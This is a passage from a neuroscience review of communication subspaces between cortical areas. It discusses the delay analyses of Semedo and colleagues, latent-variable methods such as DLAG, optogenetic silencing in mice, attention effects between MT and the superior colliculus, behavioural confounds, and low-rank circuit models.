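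At each moment in the trial, one study compared the residual fluctuations in a short window of V1 activity with those in a V2 window shifted earlier or later by some delay. It identified the V1 direction and the V2 direction whose activity was most strongly correlated, then repeated this for other delays. A stronger correlation when the V2 window comes later suggests that V1 leads.

Shortly after the grating appeared, V1 led V2, with the correlation peaking at a delay of 3 milliseconds in an example session. After the grating disappeared, V2 led V1, with a broad peak at about 15 milliseconds. V1 also led V4 at first, by about 25 milliseconds, but this order had reversed by 125 milliseconds after onset, while the grating was still on the screen.

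The imbalances are small, partly because slow fluctuations correlate at almost any delay. Semedo and colleagues summed the correlations over delays at which V1 leads, subtracted the sum over delays at which the other area leads, and divided by the total. For V1 and V2, this ratio averaged −0.040 after the grating disappeared, a split of 48% to 52%. For V1 and V4, it went from 0.088 (54% to 46%) to −0.038 (48% to 52%). "Feedback-dominated" therefore means that the summed correlations are slightly larger at delays where the other area leads V1.

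The pattern is small but consistent. It appeared in every session and vanished when the researchers shuffled the trials, so it does not come from V1 responding to the stimulus sooner. It was also absent when they compared two groups of neurons from the same area.

Semedo and colleagues argue that the early V1-to-V2 interaction uses the direct projection. They recorded from V1's output layers and V2's input layers, and the delay matches the known travel time between the areas. The interaction was also stronger when the receptive fields in the two areas were aligned. To isolate fast effects, they randomly shifted spikes within 25 milliseconds and subtracted the correlations that survived. In the five sessions with aligned fields, the remaining correlation peak averaged 0.008 and came at 2.2 milliseconds. In the five sessions with misaligned fields, it averaged 0.0025 and its timing was erratic.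 The reported p-value of 0.008 is the smallest possible with five sessions per group, so every aligned session had a higher peak than every misaligned one.

A common input that reached V1 two milliseconds before V2 would produce the same delay, but to explain the other findings it would also have to be as spatially precise as the V1–V2 projection. Direct signalling is therefore more likely. The case for direct feedback from V2 to V1 is much weaker, because the peaks were broad and the shift towards V2 leading appeared even when the receptive fields were misaligned. Semedo and colleagues think these results may reflect longer routes or feedback that both areas receive from elsewhere.

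Even the good evidence covers only part of the shared activity. The sharp peak came from spikes counted in 1-millisecond bins, where only one pair of directions rose clearly above chance. The dimension counts for the communication subspace came from 100-millisecond bins, where slower fluctuations have much more influence, and these fluctuations may not all travel by the same route.

### Different patterns in each direction

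Feedforward and feedback signals could use the same V1 activity patterns or different ones. To test this, Semedo and colleagues found the dimensions along which activity in the areas was most correlated at one time in the trial, then measured how much of the correlation between areas those dimensions captured at another time. They divided this by the amount captured by dimensions fitted at the second time, so a value of 1 means perfect generalisation. They designed the measure to ignore changes in activity within each area.

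The table gives the averages for V1 and V2, with two dimensions per area.

| Dimensions found in | Tested early | Tested mid-stimulus | Tested late | Tested after the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stimulus period | – | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Late stimulus period | 0.64 | 0.94 | – | 0.45 |
| After the stimulus | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |

The shared patterns were stable from the middle to the end of the stimulus but differed from those at its start and after it ended. They changed faster between V1 and V4 than between V1 and V2. Dimensions from the first 100-millisecond window of the response scored 0.62 in the next window for V1 and V2, but only 0.27 for V1 and V4. This fits the timing, since V4 began to lead during that second window, while V1 and V2 were still far from reversing.

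Semedo and colleagues conclude that feedforward and feedback signals use separate channels, which would let feedback reach V1 without directly disturbing what V1 sends on. The V1–V2 data are ambiguous. Feedback dominated only when the screen was blank, so the patterns might have changed because the stimulus had gone. The V1–V4 data are better evidence because the neurons were still responding to the grating, but these data come from two monkeys and one dimension per area. A score of 0.27 also leaves some overlap, and the same neurons took part in signaling in both directions.

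Semedo's regression, which identified the original communication subspace, covered one second of the response to the grating, with no delay between the areas. Over that second, the V1–V2 interaction went from mainly feedforward to almost perfectly balanced between feedforward and feedback. The dimensions of V1 activity that predict V2 activity therefore probably include some through which V2 influences V1.

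### Separating signals that cross at the same time

Delayed canonical correlation shows which direction dominates at a given moment, but it can't separate two signals that travel in opposite directions at once. *Uncovering motifs of concurrent signaling across multiple neuronal populations* (Gokcen, Jasper and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can. It builds on DLAG (delayed latents across groups), an earlier version for two populations.

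The model explains recorded activity as a sum of a few hidden signals, or latent variables. In simplified form, for two areas,

x(t) = c₁s₁(t) + c₂s₂(t) + … + noise

y(t) = d₁s₁(t − D₁) + d₂s₂(t − D₂) + … + noise.

Each signal s has weights c on the neurons of the first area, weights d on those of the second, and its own delay D. If D is positive, the signal appears in the first area before the second. The model assumes that each signal varies smoothly over time and estimates the signals, weights and delays together. It also pushes a signal's weights to zero in any area where the signal explains little of the activity, so a private signal is one with nonzero weights in only one area.

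The delays matter because correlations without timing cannot distinguish two signals from mixtures of them. Gokcen and colleagues showed this by simulating two equally strong signals that crossed three populations in opposite directions, taking 15 milliseconds to travel from each population to the next. A comparable method without delays returned two mixtures, while the new method recovered both signals and estimated their delays with an average error of 0.16 milliseconds. That simulation had very little noise. In another with realistic noise and 100 trials, the average error was 1.14 milliseconds, still small compared with most delays between areas.

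In the V1–V2 recordings discussed earlier, the method found signals in both directions as well as signals confined to one area. *Flexibility of signaling across and within visual cortical areas V1 and V2* (Krishna, 2025) applied a latent-variable model to recordings of hundreds of neurons in these areas, also in anaesthetised macaques, and found that feedforward and feedback signals contributed equally to explaining the activity. If that holds for Semedo's monkeys, a regression that treats V1 as the source and V2 as the target could reflect signals from V2 as much as signals from V1.

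If area A fluctuates with both B and C, all three may share one signal, or A may share a different signal with each. Analysing one pair at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Gokcen and colleagues recorded from V1, V2 and a third visual area, V3d. In one session, the receptive fields of V1 and V3d overlapped and those of V2 lay elsewhere. V1 and V3d shared signals that V2 lacked, and these appeared in V1 first. V2 took part mainly in one slow signal common to all three areas, which appeared first in V3d, then in V2 two milliseconds later and in V1 four milliseconds after that.

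Gokcen and colleagues give at least three possible explanations for this slow signal. V3d might send it to V2, which relays it to V1; V3d might send it to both, with different travel times; or an unrecorded area might send it to all three. Delays narrow the possibilities but don't identify the right one. The method also assumes that each delay stays constant throughout the experiment. Kong and colleagues list later models that let the delay depend on the signal's frequency or change during a trial.

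### Silencing one area while recording the other

The direct way to find out whether one area affects another is to switch off the first. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Mitra Javadzadeh and Sonja Hofer did this in mice, with V1 and a neighbouring area, LM, which they treat as the mouse counterpart of V2.

The experimenters gave inhibitory neurons in one area a light-sensitive protein, so that a pulse of light made them suppress their neighbours. A 150-millisecond pulse reduced firing in that area by a median of more than 90%. Electrodes recorded neurons in a part of the other area that responds to the same region of the visual field. The mice saw one of two gratings for half a second and had to lick for one (the "go" stimulus) but not the other ("no-go"). Some trials had no pulse, and in the rest it began at one of eight times, about 65 milliseconds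 apart.

Silencing V1 reduced the firing of LM neurons by a median of 33%. Silencing LM changed V1 firing by a median of only 4%, but some V1 neurons fired much more and others much less. Firing changed significantly in at least one time window in 47% of V1 neurons when LM was silenced, and in 55% of LM neurons when V1 was silenced. Measuring only average activity would have suggested that LM hardly affects V1.

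Silencing LM early in the stimulus made a decoder of V1 activity worse at distinguishing the two gratings and slowed the mice's responses. Silencing LM later had no significant effect on either. Early silencing of V1 also slowed the mice and made them less accurate.

To describe the source area's influence on the whole target population, Javadzadeh and Hofer treated each trial's activity in the target area as a point and found the direction that best separated trials with the source silenced from normal trials. This "communication direction" describes how the target's activity depends on the source at that moment. They then measured the cosine of the angle between communication directions from different time windows, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal.

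The similarity fell quickly as the windows moved apart. For V1's influence on LM, it decayed exponentially with a time constant of 122 milliseconds on go trials and 121 on no-go trials. For LM's influence on V1, the time constant was 121 milliseconds on no-go trials but only 15 on go trials (confidence interval 0 to 46). After one 65-millisecond step, a time constant of 121 milliseconds leaves 58% of the initial value, while a constant of 15 leaves about 1%. The experiment could not follow changes within a step, so the 15-millisecond estimate mainly shows that the direction had already changed by the next window.

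The size of the influence stayed constant while its direction changed. Trial-averaged activity within each area also kept nearly the same pattern throughout the stimulus. To check that noise had not produced the decay, the researchers simulated data in which silencing had the same effect on each neuron at all times. The directions changed more slowly in the simulated data than in the recordings. The difference between go and no-go trials was present before the mice began to lick, so licking did not cause it.

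Javadzadeh and Hofer interpret the result as shifting communication subspaces, but a fixed connection can also produce shifting effects. Suppose source activity moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1) and the target receives input only from neurons 2 and 3. The two source patterns have a cosine of 0.99, but the target receives (1, 0) and then (0, 1), which are orthogonal. A large component that doesn't reach the target can thus make source activity look stable while the small part that the target receives changes completely. Javadzadeh and Hofer repeated their comparison using only the 20% of source neurons whose activity changed most over time, and still found that activity changed more slowly than communication directions. This check would detect the change in the example, but it could miss a change spread thinly over many neurons.

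The experiment shows that each area affects the other, which no regression could show. It does not identify the route, because an influence can pass through the thalamus as well as through the direct projection. It also does not measure rank, because the analysis returns one direction in the target per window, however many dimensions the source acts through. And because silencing removes all the source's activity at once, including private patterns, the experiment does not show which source patterns produced the effect.

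### How well delays reflect influence

Researchers can check silencing results against ordinary two-area recordings from the same task, but few experiments combine the two. Saiki-Ishikawa, Agrios and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices*, did both in mice reaching for water. They used light to silence either the premotor or the primary motor area for 50 milliseconds at the start of the reach. Silencing the premotor area changed firing in the primary motor area more than silencing the primary motor area changed firing in the premotor area.

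They then looked for this inequality in recordings without silencing, using several common methods.

| Method | Did it reveal the stronger premotor influence? |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation at delays up to 30 ms | No, the match was almost equally good at every delay |
| DLAG | Yes, the premotor area led by a median of 16 ms |
| Granger causality, pairs of neurons | No, slightly more pairs favoured the opposite direction (69% against 60%) |
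| Transfer entropy, pairs of neurons | No (29.4% against 29.1%) |

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much one neuron's past firing improves predictions of another's future firing. Their failure here casts doubt on inferring direction from prediction alone. DLAG did better, which supports using separate delays for separate signals, though it found signals in both directions. The failure of canonical correlation casts less doubt on the visual-cortex results than it appears to, because Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues applied the method to average responses, while Semedo and colleagues had used trial-by-trial fluctuations.

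The researchers also fitted networks of two connected populations to the data. The networks reproduced the unequal effects of silencing even though the premotor population did not send the stronger input. The primary motor population depended more on the input it received. So neither the effect of silencing an area nor the delay between areas directly measures how much signal passes between them.

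### Behaviour as a common input

In awake animals, the most obvious common input is the animal's behaviour. Arousal and movement affect neurons across much of the brain, and both vary from trial to trial. Semedo's monkeys were anaesthetised and not moving, but awake monkeys may be more like mice. Hidalgo and Dellaferrera (2025) emphasise that visual areas share non-visual variability in macaques as well as in mice.

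Oude Lohuis and colleagues addressed this problem by identifying the cells that connect the areas. They injected viruses that travel backwards along nerve fibres to label V1 neurons projecting to the visual area PM and PM neurons projecting back to V1. They could then compare how well labelled neurons and their unlabelled neighbours accounted for activity elsewhere. A signal that V1 sends to PM should be stronger in the V1 neurons that project there, while one that reaches all of V1 should appear equally in both groups.

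Although most of the shared variability followed behaviour, labelled neurons accounted for more of the activity in their own target area than unlabelled neurons did, in both directions. Removing the behavioural component made this difference clearer. The remaining shared variability was specific to the target area, as one would expect of signals in a particular projection.

The unlabelled neurons carried the same shared signals, but more weakly. This agrees with Semedo's simulations, in which neurons without a projection to the target could still predict its activity. It also means a communication subspace estimated from a random sample of V1 neurons can reflect a real signal even if the sample includes few of the cells that send it.

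This is the best evidence so far that direct projections carry part of the low-dimensional activity that areas share, but it comes from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. Labelling also doesn't establish which way the signals travel. The V1 neurons that project to PM were most strongly correlated with the PM neurons that project back to V1, so a labelled V1 neuron might predict PM activity because it drives PM, because PM drives it, or both.

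Removing behaviour statistically can leave a spurious channel if the measure of behaviour is incomplete. In the earlier example, suppose that z is arousal and that the experimenter measures only pupil size, which equals z plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting the part of x and y that pupil size predicts leaves a variance of 1.5 in each and a covariance of 0.5. Regression on what remains still explains 0.5²/1.5², or 11%, of the variance, even though the areas are not connected. The opposite error is also possible, because the subtraction discards any real signal between the areas that varies with behaviour.

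This dispute recurs in the published reviews of the discrete-channels study by Yu and colleagues. They sorted neurons in mouse visual areas into 65 classes by their responses to moving gratings, then into six broader groups. Trial-to-trial correlations were highest between neurons of the same group, whether they were in the same area or different ones. The correlations measured with gratings resembled those measured with natural videos. Yu and colleagues concluded that separate channels broadcast different kinds of visual information across areas with little mixing.

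One reviewer objected that behaviour could produce this structure without any channels. Running and facial movements multiply visual responses, so they add the most variability to neurons that respond strongly. Suppose two neurons each fire 10 spikes on average to a grating and a third fires 1, all with independent Poisson noise. If arousal scales all three responses up and down together with a standard deviation of 20%, the correlation is 0.29 between the two responsive neurons and 0.10 between either of them and the third. Neurons with similar tuning are then more strongly correlated in every area that arousal affects, even if they are not connected.

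Yu and colleagues replied that their mice sat quietly and that pupil size explained only 3% of the variance in neural activity, about a tenth of what the stimulus explained. When they subtracted the pupil-related activity, the correlations remained similar across stimuli. In their simulations, external modulation could produce this similarity only if it contributed more than a third as much as the stimulus did.

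The reply makes a purely behavioural explanation less likely. The reviewer still thought it failed to show that the correlations among similarly tuned neurons are independent of behaviour, and the numbers support that view. If the same arousal signal explains 3% of the variance in each of two neurons, that signal alone would give them a correlation of 0.03. This is not obviously negligible, because correlations between single neurons are generally small, averaging 0.07 in Semedo's monkeys. Pupil size also misses much of what a mouse does with its face and body.

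The same reviewer questioned whether the channels are discrete. A clustering method divides neurons into groups even when their tuning varies continuously, and 65 classes from 72 grating conditions look more like a continuum than a few channels. Yu and colleagues did not directly test whether groups explain the correlations better than similarity of tuning does. Six channels would suggest a low-rank map, while a continuum of tuning could require many more dimensions.

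### The step that still needs an experiment

The different kinds of experiment support different parts of the inference from prediction to signalling.

| Part of the inference | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The areas affect each other | Silencing in mice | Well, in both directions |
| V1 leads V2 | Delays in monkeys | Well soon after a stimulus appears, but signals also run the other way |
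| Signals take the direct route | Millisecond delays with aligned receptive fields, labelled projection neurons | Moderately, for part of the shared activity |
| Common input is not responsible | Removal of behavioural signals in awake mice | Poorly, since behaviour accounts for most of the shared variability |
| Only a few source dimensions affect the target | Regression and latent-variable models | By correlation only |

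The last row distinguishes a communication subspace from an ordinary connection. To test it, an experimenter would first estimate the subspace from spontaneous fluctuations, then stimulate two sets of V1 neurons while recording V2. The stimulation would produce two V1 patterns of equal size, one inside the subspace and one outside it. If the hypothesis is correct, V2 should respond to the first pattern and respond little or not at all to the second.

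The experimenter would have to record V1 at the same time, because V1's local connections could turn a private pattern into a predictive one within milliseconds. If V2 responded equally to both patterns from the start, the subspace would describe the fluctuations that the two areas usually share, and V2 could receive many others.

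## How communication changes with attention, task and behavioural state

An animal can shift its attention in a fraction of a second, far faster than it could grow new fibres between brain areas. If communication subspaces help direct signals, the brain must be able to change what a target area receives without changing its anatomy.

### Three ways to change what a target receives

1. Source activity can move into or out of an unchanged subspace, as it seems to when a monkey goes from preparing a reach to making it.
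2. Transmission along the subspace can become stronger or weaker, for example because the target neurons become more responsive.
3. The subspace itself can change, so that the target follows different source patterns. To do this quickly, existing synapses would have to become more or less effective.

All three kinds of change can improve prediction by the same amount. Suppose the source has two uncorrelated neurons, neuron 1 with a variance of 1 and neuron 2 with a variance of 4. The target receives only neuron 1's activity, with a weight of 1, plus noise with a variance of 4. The source then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the target's variance. The table shows the effect of each kind of change.

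| What changes | Variance explained by a refitted model | Variance explained using the old weights | Correlation between old model's predictions and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The two neurons exchange variances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Neuron 1's weight doubles | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.71 |
| The weight moves from neuron 1 to neuron 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0 |

We can distinguish the three changes by testing the old weights on the new data, but not by counting dimensions, because the subspace has one dimension in every row. If only the source activity has changed, the old weights still predict perfectly. If transmission has doubled, their predictions are half the right size, which increases the squared error but doesn't change the correlation. If the subspace has changed, the old weights no longer predict the new data.

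A further test, Wu and Pillow's input alignment index, stays at 0 when the weight doubles but rises to 1 in the other two cases, because the target then follows the source's largest fluctuations. These tests assume that both source neurons vary enough in each condition to reveal their weights, but real neurons may not.

### Attention in monkeys

In *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021) looked for such changes in two monkeys. They recorded from MT, a cortical area whose neurons respond to visual motion, and from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements.

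Two small patches of moving stripes flashed on and off together, one inside the receptive fields of the recorded neurons and one on the opposite side of the screen. After an unpredictable number of flashes, one patch changed direction and the monkey had to look at it. In each block of about 100 trials, a cue indicated which patch would change, and it was right 80% of the time. At medium difficulty, the monkeys detected 76.5% of changes at the cued location and 51.8% at the other. The researchers analysed only flashes before the change, so the images were the same in both attention conditions.

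Over 15 sessions, they recorded an average of 20 units in MT and 23 in the colliculus. They split each population randomly in half and used one half to predict both the other half and half of the other area's population. They repeated this 20 times per session, using the same number of flashes for each attention condition.

| Prediction | Dimensions, attention on the receptive fields | Dimensions, attention elsewhere | Did attention improve accuracy? |
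|---|---|---|---|
| MT to colliculus | 1.8 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Colliculus to MT | 1.6 | 1.55 | Yes |
| MT to MT | 3.67 | 3.74 | No |
| Colliculus to colliculus | 4.0 | 3.9 | No |

Attention can raise firing rates, which might make every neuron easier to predict. If that explained the improvement in prediction between areas, prediction within each area should also have improved, but it did not. The improvement between areas was also unrelated to changes in the average correlation between pairs of neurons.

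A separate data set of 32 sessions from V1 and MT showed the same improvement in accuracy. Each session included only one MT neuron, and a map to a single neuron can't have more than one dimension, so these recordings can't be used to test whether the subspace changed.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Srinath and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions stayed about the same, but not that the dimensions themselves did. When they used models from one attention condition to predict activity in the other, the within-area models did almost as well as before, but the between-area models lost accuracy. Srinath and colleagues say this doesn't necessarily mean that the subspace moved, and the example above supports them. In that example, doubling a weight lowers a swapped model's score in both directions, from 0.50 to 0.375 and from 0.20 to 0, without changing the pattern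 that the target follows.

One suggestion is that the subspace is fixed but nonlinear. For example, if a target neuron's response is the square of its input, a small fluctuation has three times the effect around an input of 3 as around an input of 1. Attention could therefore strengthen transmission by raising the average input, without changing any synapses. An earlier analysis from the laboratory that suggested this also favoured a fixed readout, in which attention changed activity in visual cortex but had little effect on how premotor neurons used it.

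Prediction improved in both directions, so attention might have strengthened an input that both areas receive, not a signal from MT.

Circuit models can reproduce the main finding. In *Distributed and dynamical communication*, attention improved prediction between a simulated sensory area and a simulated association area at every rank. The estimated number of dimensions rose from three to four, but three gave 98.4% of the full model's performance. Synchrony between the areas also increased, so better prediction and stronger coherence can be compatible explanations. Stronger feedback also enhances communication in the model from *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*.

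### Several networks sharing one region

Attention to a location changes how strongly activity in two areas is related. A region that projects to many others also needs a way to control which of them receive a signal. In *Multiplexed subspaces route neural activity across brain-wide networks* (2025), MacDowell, Libby and colleagues recorded neurons in eight regions of the mouse brain while imaging activity across the cortex. They found that different dimensions of a single region's activity were related to activity in different networks of regions.

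"Multiplexed" comes from telecommunications, where it means that several signals share one line. In the earlier three-neuron example, A received the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and B the sum of neurons 2 and 3. Suppose A and B belong to different networks. If neuron 2 fires one more spike and neuron 3 one fewer, A's input rises by 1 and B's stays the same. If neuron 2 fires one more and neuron 1 one fewer, only B's input rises. The source can make both changes at once, (−1, 2, −1), so that each network receives its own signal even though neuron 2 contributes to both.

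In the mouse recordings, the active network changed from moment to moment. A network was more active when a region's activity aligned better with the subspace dimension associated with that network. Activity moving into and out of fixed subspaces would produce this relation, but so could an unrecorded common input.

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* also reports separate subspaces for separate signals, in this case between three prefrontal areas and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour. One signal concerned what the animal was looking at (the content) and the other the state of its gaze. To isolate the content signal, the researchers paired data from two areas that had the same content but different gaze states. The animal has only one gaze state at a time, so the paired activity must have come from different moments. This removes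 the trial-by-trial fluctuations that the areas share, so the remaining correlation is poor evidence that they communicate.

### Links with behaviour

If the brain uses a communication subspace to do a task, activity in that subspace should relate to performance. Binish, Knight and Helfrich (2025), in *A Communication Subspace Relays Behaviorally-relevant Information from Human Prefrontal to Motor Cortex*, tested this in 12 people with epilepsy who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain. The participants responded faster to targets they could predict. This benefit did not show up in conventional analyses of each area, but prefrontal activity projected onto the prefrontal-to-motor subspace had a correlation of 0.79 with behaviour.

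With one value for each of 12 people, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.94, so the link could be moderate or very strong. The electrodes also record the summed activity of many cells, so the dimensions are patterns across electrodes rather than across neurons.

*Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns* found that, in animals doing a spatial memory task, activity in the subspaces shared by the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex predicted behaviour, while local activity in either region did not. The shared activity also varied with the strength of the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation prominent in the hippocampus.

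Neither result shows that the subspace changed, since the activity within it could have varied instead. Karimi and Orlandi compared the same mice doing a visual task and passively watching a replay, and found that the total activity in one area that could be predicted from another depended on whether the mice were engaged in the task. The two conditions may also differ in arousal and movement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of engagement.

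### A fixed connection that appears to change

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* shows how a fixed connection could pass different signals in different contexts. It began with recordings from rats that heard two sounds at once for a quarter of a second, a high or low warble from both speakers and a burst of noise from the left or right speaker. In some blocks of trials, the rats had to use the pitch of the warble to decide whether to lick for a reward, and in others they had to use the location of the noise.

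Neurons in the primary auditory cortex (A1) carried information about both features, regardless of which was relevant. A decoder trained on trials where a feature was irrelevant also worked on trials where it was relevant, but a decoder trained on relevant trials did much worse on irrelevant ones. The researchers concluded that A1 always represents a feature along one direction and adds activity along a second direction when the feature is relevant. In the medial prefrontal cortex, they could decode only the relevant feature.

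They then trained an artificial network on a similar task to see how it selected the right feature. It used two groups of neurons, each of which passed on its preferred feature in only one context. In the other context, extra input pushed the group towards the flat top of its response curve, where sounds could hardly change its firing. The group that passed on the relevant feature therefore had the lower firing rate before the sound.

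This let the researchers look for the same groups in A1. Of 130 neurons, 48 fired less before the sound in location blocks and 36 fired less in pitch blocks. The first group responded selectively to the sound that called for a lick in location blocks, and the second did so in pitch blocks. Both groups were more selective than randomly chosen groups of neurons (p = 0.03 and 0.004).

The researchers next modelled both areas, with a rank-one connection in each direction. The simulated prefrontal cortex stores the current context and sends it to A1, where it reduces the gain (the strength of the response to sound) of neurons that prefer the irrelevant feature. The relevant feature then produces activity along the one A1 direction that the connection to prefrontal cortex transmits. The change in gain thus moves A1 activity into a fixed subspace without strengthening the connection between the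 areas.

Canonical correlation analysis of the simulated activity gave orthogonal leading communication dimensions for the two contexts, although the connections never changed.

Communication subspaces fitted separately in two contexts can differ even when the mapping between areas is the same. Suppose a target receives the sum of two source neurons, so the true weights are (1, 1). If only neuron 1 fluctuates in one context and only neuron 2 in the other, separate regressions with a small ridge penalty give weights of about (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are orthogonal, and each model fails completely in the other context. Fitting both contexts together recovers (1, 1) and predicts the target in each context as well as the separate models do. Comparing the accuracy of one shared map with that of two separate maps is therefore a better test of whether the mapping has changed than the angle between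 subspaces or the accuracy of swapped models.

Each recording came from either A1 or prefrontal cortex. Testing whether rats select sounds through fixed connections, as the model does, would require recording both areas simultaneously.

### Letting a third variable change the map

Researchers can fit separate models when there are two contexts, but running speed or arousal varies continuously. Dividing it into bins leaves less data for each model. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* instead fits one model in which the map depends on the animal's state. In the notation used earlier, its central part is

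y = (W + ΔW(z))ᵀx + noise, with ΔW(z) = Σᵢ (cᵢᵀz) aᵢbᵢᵀ.

Here z is the vector of state variables, such as running speed and pupil diameter, with their averages subtracted, and W is the average map. Each term in the sum is a multiplicative interaction channel that links a source pattern aᵢ to a target pattern bᵢ. A weighted sum of the state variables, cᵢᵀz, sets how much the channel adds to or subtracts from that link.

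For example, suppose the average weight between two neurons is 1 and a channel adds 0.5z. The weight is then 0.5 when z is −1 and 1.5 when z is 1. If the average weight were 0, the source would excite the target in one state and suppress it in the other, and ordinary regression would find no connection.

The method first subtracts whatever the state variables predict linearly in each population, so that arousal driving both areas isn't mistaken for an interaction between them. It then fits W by reduced-rank regression with a ridge penalty, and fits the channels to the remaining target activity. A shuffling test checks whether the channels are real. In simulations without modulation, the full method never detected a channel, but without the shuffling test it falsely detected one 34% of the time.

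The next step is to compare each channel with the average communication subspace. A channel's source and target patterns can each lie inside or outside the corresponding subspace, which gives four possibilities.

| Source pattern | Target pattern | Effect of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | Changes interactions among patterns already involved |
| Outside | Inside | Lets new source patterns interact with the usual target patterns |
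| Inside | Outside | Lets the usual source patterns interact with new target patterns |
| Outside | Outside | Creates an interaction between new patterns in both populations |

A real channel is usually a mixture of the four cases in the table. If θ is the angle between a pattern and its subspace, a fraction cos²θ of the pattern's squared length lies inside the subspace and the rest lies outside. Multiplying the source and target fractions gives the share of each case. For a source angle of 60 degrees and a target angle of 30 degrees, the fractions inside are 0.25 and 0.75, and the shares are 19%, 56%, 6% and 19%, in the order of the table.

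These shares need correcting for chance, because a population usually has many more dimensions outside the subspace than inside it. In a population of 50 neurons with a one-dimensional subspace, a random pattern has on average 98% of its squared length outside the subspace. The researchers subtract the shares expected by chance, but this can hide a real effect. In one simulation, a quarter of the channel's strength came from source patterns outside the subspace, yet the corrected share was close to zero. The researchers therefore also refit the channels with the source pattern, the target pattern or both restricted to the subspace, and check whether predictions get worse.

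The method was applied to mice watching gratings or natural movies. The source was nerve fibres that reach V1 from the anterior cingulate area, part of prefrontal cortex, and the target was inhibitory neurons in V1 called VIP cells. The behavioural variables in z were pupil diameter and running speed.

Forcing the source patterns to stay inside the average subspace significantly worsened the predictions, but forcing the target patterns to do so didn't. Behavioural state apparently changed which prefrontal patterns were linked to V1, while the V1 patterns involved stayed much the same.

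The effect was small. Only 13 of 28 sessions had significant modulation, and in those the channels accounted for about 0.7% of the variance in VIP activity. The effect could also arise without any change in the connections. If a neuron's response is the square of its total input, x + z, the response contains the product 2xz, which the method would identify as a channel. Srinath and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since a fixed nonlinear relation can look like a changing linear map.

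### Why some subspaces look fixed and others don't

There is evidence that communication between cortical areas changes over timescales from milliseconds to days, with signs of stability at timescales in between. In the silencing experiments of *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, the affected activity pattern in the target area changed within about 120 milliseconds, and even faster for feedback during rewarded stimuli.

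Monkeys can learn within a few tens of trials to move accurately when visual feedback about their movements is rotated. According to *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning*, activity in primary motor and premotor cortex changes during this learning, but the statistical relations among the neurons in each area stay largely the same. On a longer timescale, Veuthey, Derosier and colleagues (2020) found that the activity patterns shared by motor and premotor cortex changed as rats learned to reach for and grasp an object (*Single-trial cross-area neural population dynamics during long-term skill learning*).

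| Study | Animals | What varied | What changed between the areas | What stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* | Mice | Time within a stimulus | Direction of the effect in the target | Size of the effect |
| *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* | Mice | Arousal and running | Source patterns | Target patterns |
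| Srinath and colleagues | Monkeys | Attention, in blocks of trials | Prediction accuracy and fitted weights | Number of dimensions |
| Veuthey and colleagues | Rats | Long-term learning | Shared activity patterns | – |

Fast changes also occur in monkeys, where the dimensions shared by V1 and V4 changed substantially from one 100-millisecond window to the next, so species doesn't explain the difference. Time scale alone doesn't explain it either, because the studies found changes at both the shortest and longest time scales.

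Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A subspace can rotate by 90 degrees without changing its number of dimensions, so the stable number that Srinath and colleagues found is compatible with the rapid rotation in mice. Their 200-millisecond counting window was also longer than the time in which the mouse patterns changed, so it would have averaged over changes that fast, leaving only overall differences between attention conditions.

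Stable subspaces may also help an area serve several tasks. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* found that the communication subspaces of premotor, motor and touch cortex aligned better with patterns in each area's own activity that were common to different tasks than with patterns specific to one. An area could then use the same subspace in a new task and change only the activity it sends through that subspace.

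The two mouse studies of feedback to V1 are harder to reconcile. The target patterns stayed stable when the feedback came from prefrontal cortex but changed rapidly when it came from the neighbouring visual area LM. A difference in task isn't enough to explain this, because the patterns affected by LM also changed in untrained mice that were only watching. However, the prefrontal study recorded only one type of inhibitory neuron, and its calcium imaging was too slow to reveal changes over tens of milliseconds. Silencing LM also removes its effects through every route, while the regression finds only activity that the two populations share.

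Recording V1 neurons of all types electrically, at the same time as both sources, would remove the differences in cell type and recording speed. Multiplicative interaction channels that use time after stimulus onset and arousal as state variables could then show whether the target patterns really are more stable for one source than for the other.

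## Circuit explanations for low-dimensional communication

Regression can be used to estimate how many dimensions of V1 activity predict V2 activity, but not to determine what in the circuit keeps that number low. The connections between the areas might transmit only a few activity patterns, V1 might produce only a few, or activity within V2 might obscure some that arrive. These explanations can be true together, and an input common to both areas could also contribute.

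### Low-rank connections

The most direct explanation is that the matrix of synaptic weights between two areas has low rank. Clark and Beiran (2025), in *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, worked out what such connections would do in a network of several regions, each with very many neurons.

Connections within a region combine a random component with a rank-one component that favours a single activity pattern. Rank-one links also connect the regions. Each link is driven by one activity pattern in the source region and evokes one pattern in the target region.

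Strong random connections make a region's activity fluctuate chaotically in many dimensions, but almost none of this activity reaches other regions. In a region of 10,000 neurons, a random pattern drives a link to another region about 1% (1/√10,000) as strongly as a perfectly aligned pattern of the same size. For a signal to pass from region 1 through region 2 to region 3, the pattern it evokes in region 2 must overlap with the one that region 3 reads. If region 1 evokes (1, 1, 0) and region 3 reads (1, −1, 0), the signal stops in region 2.

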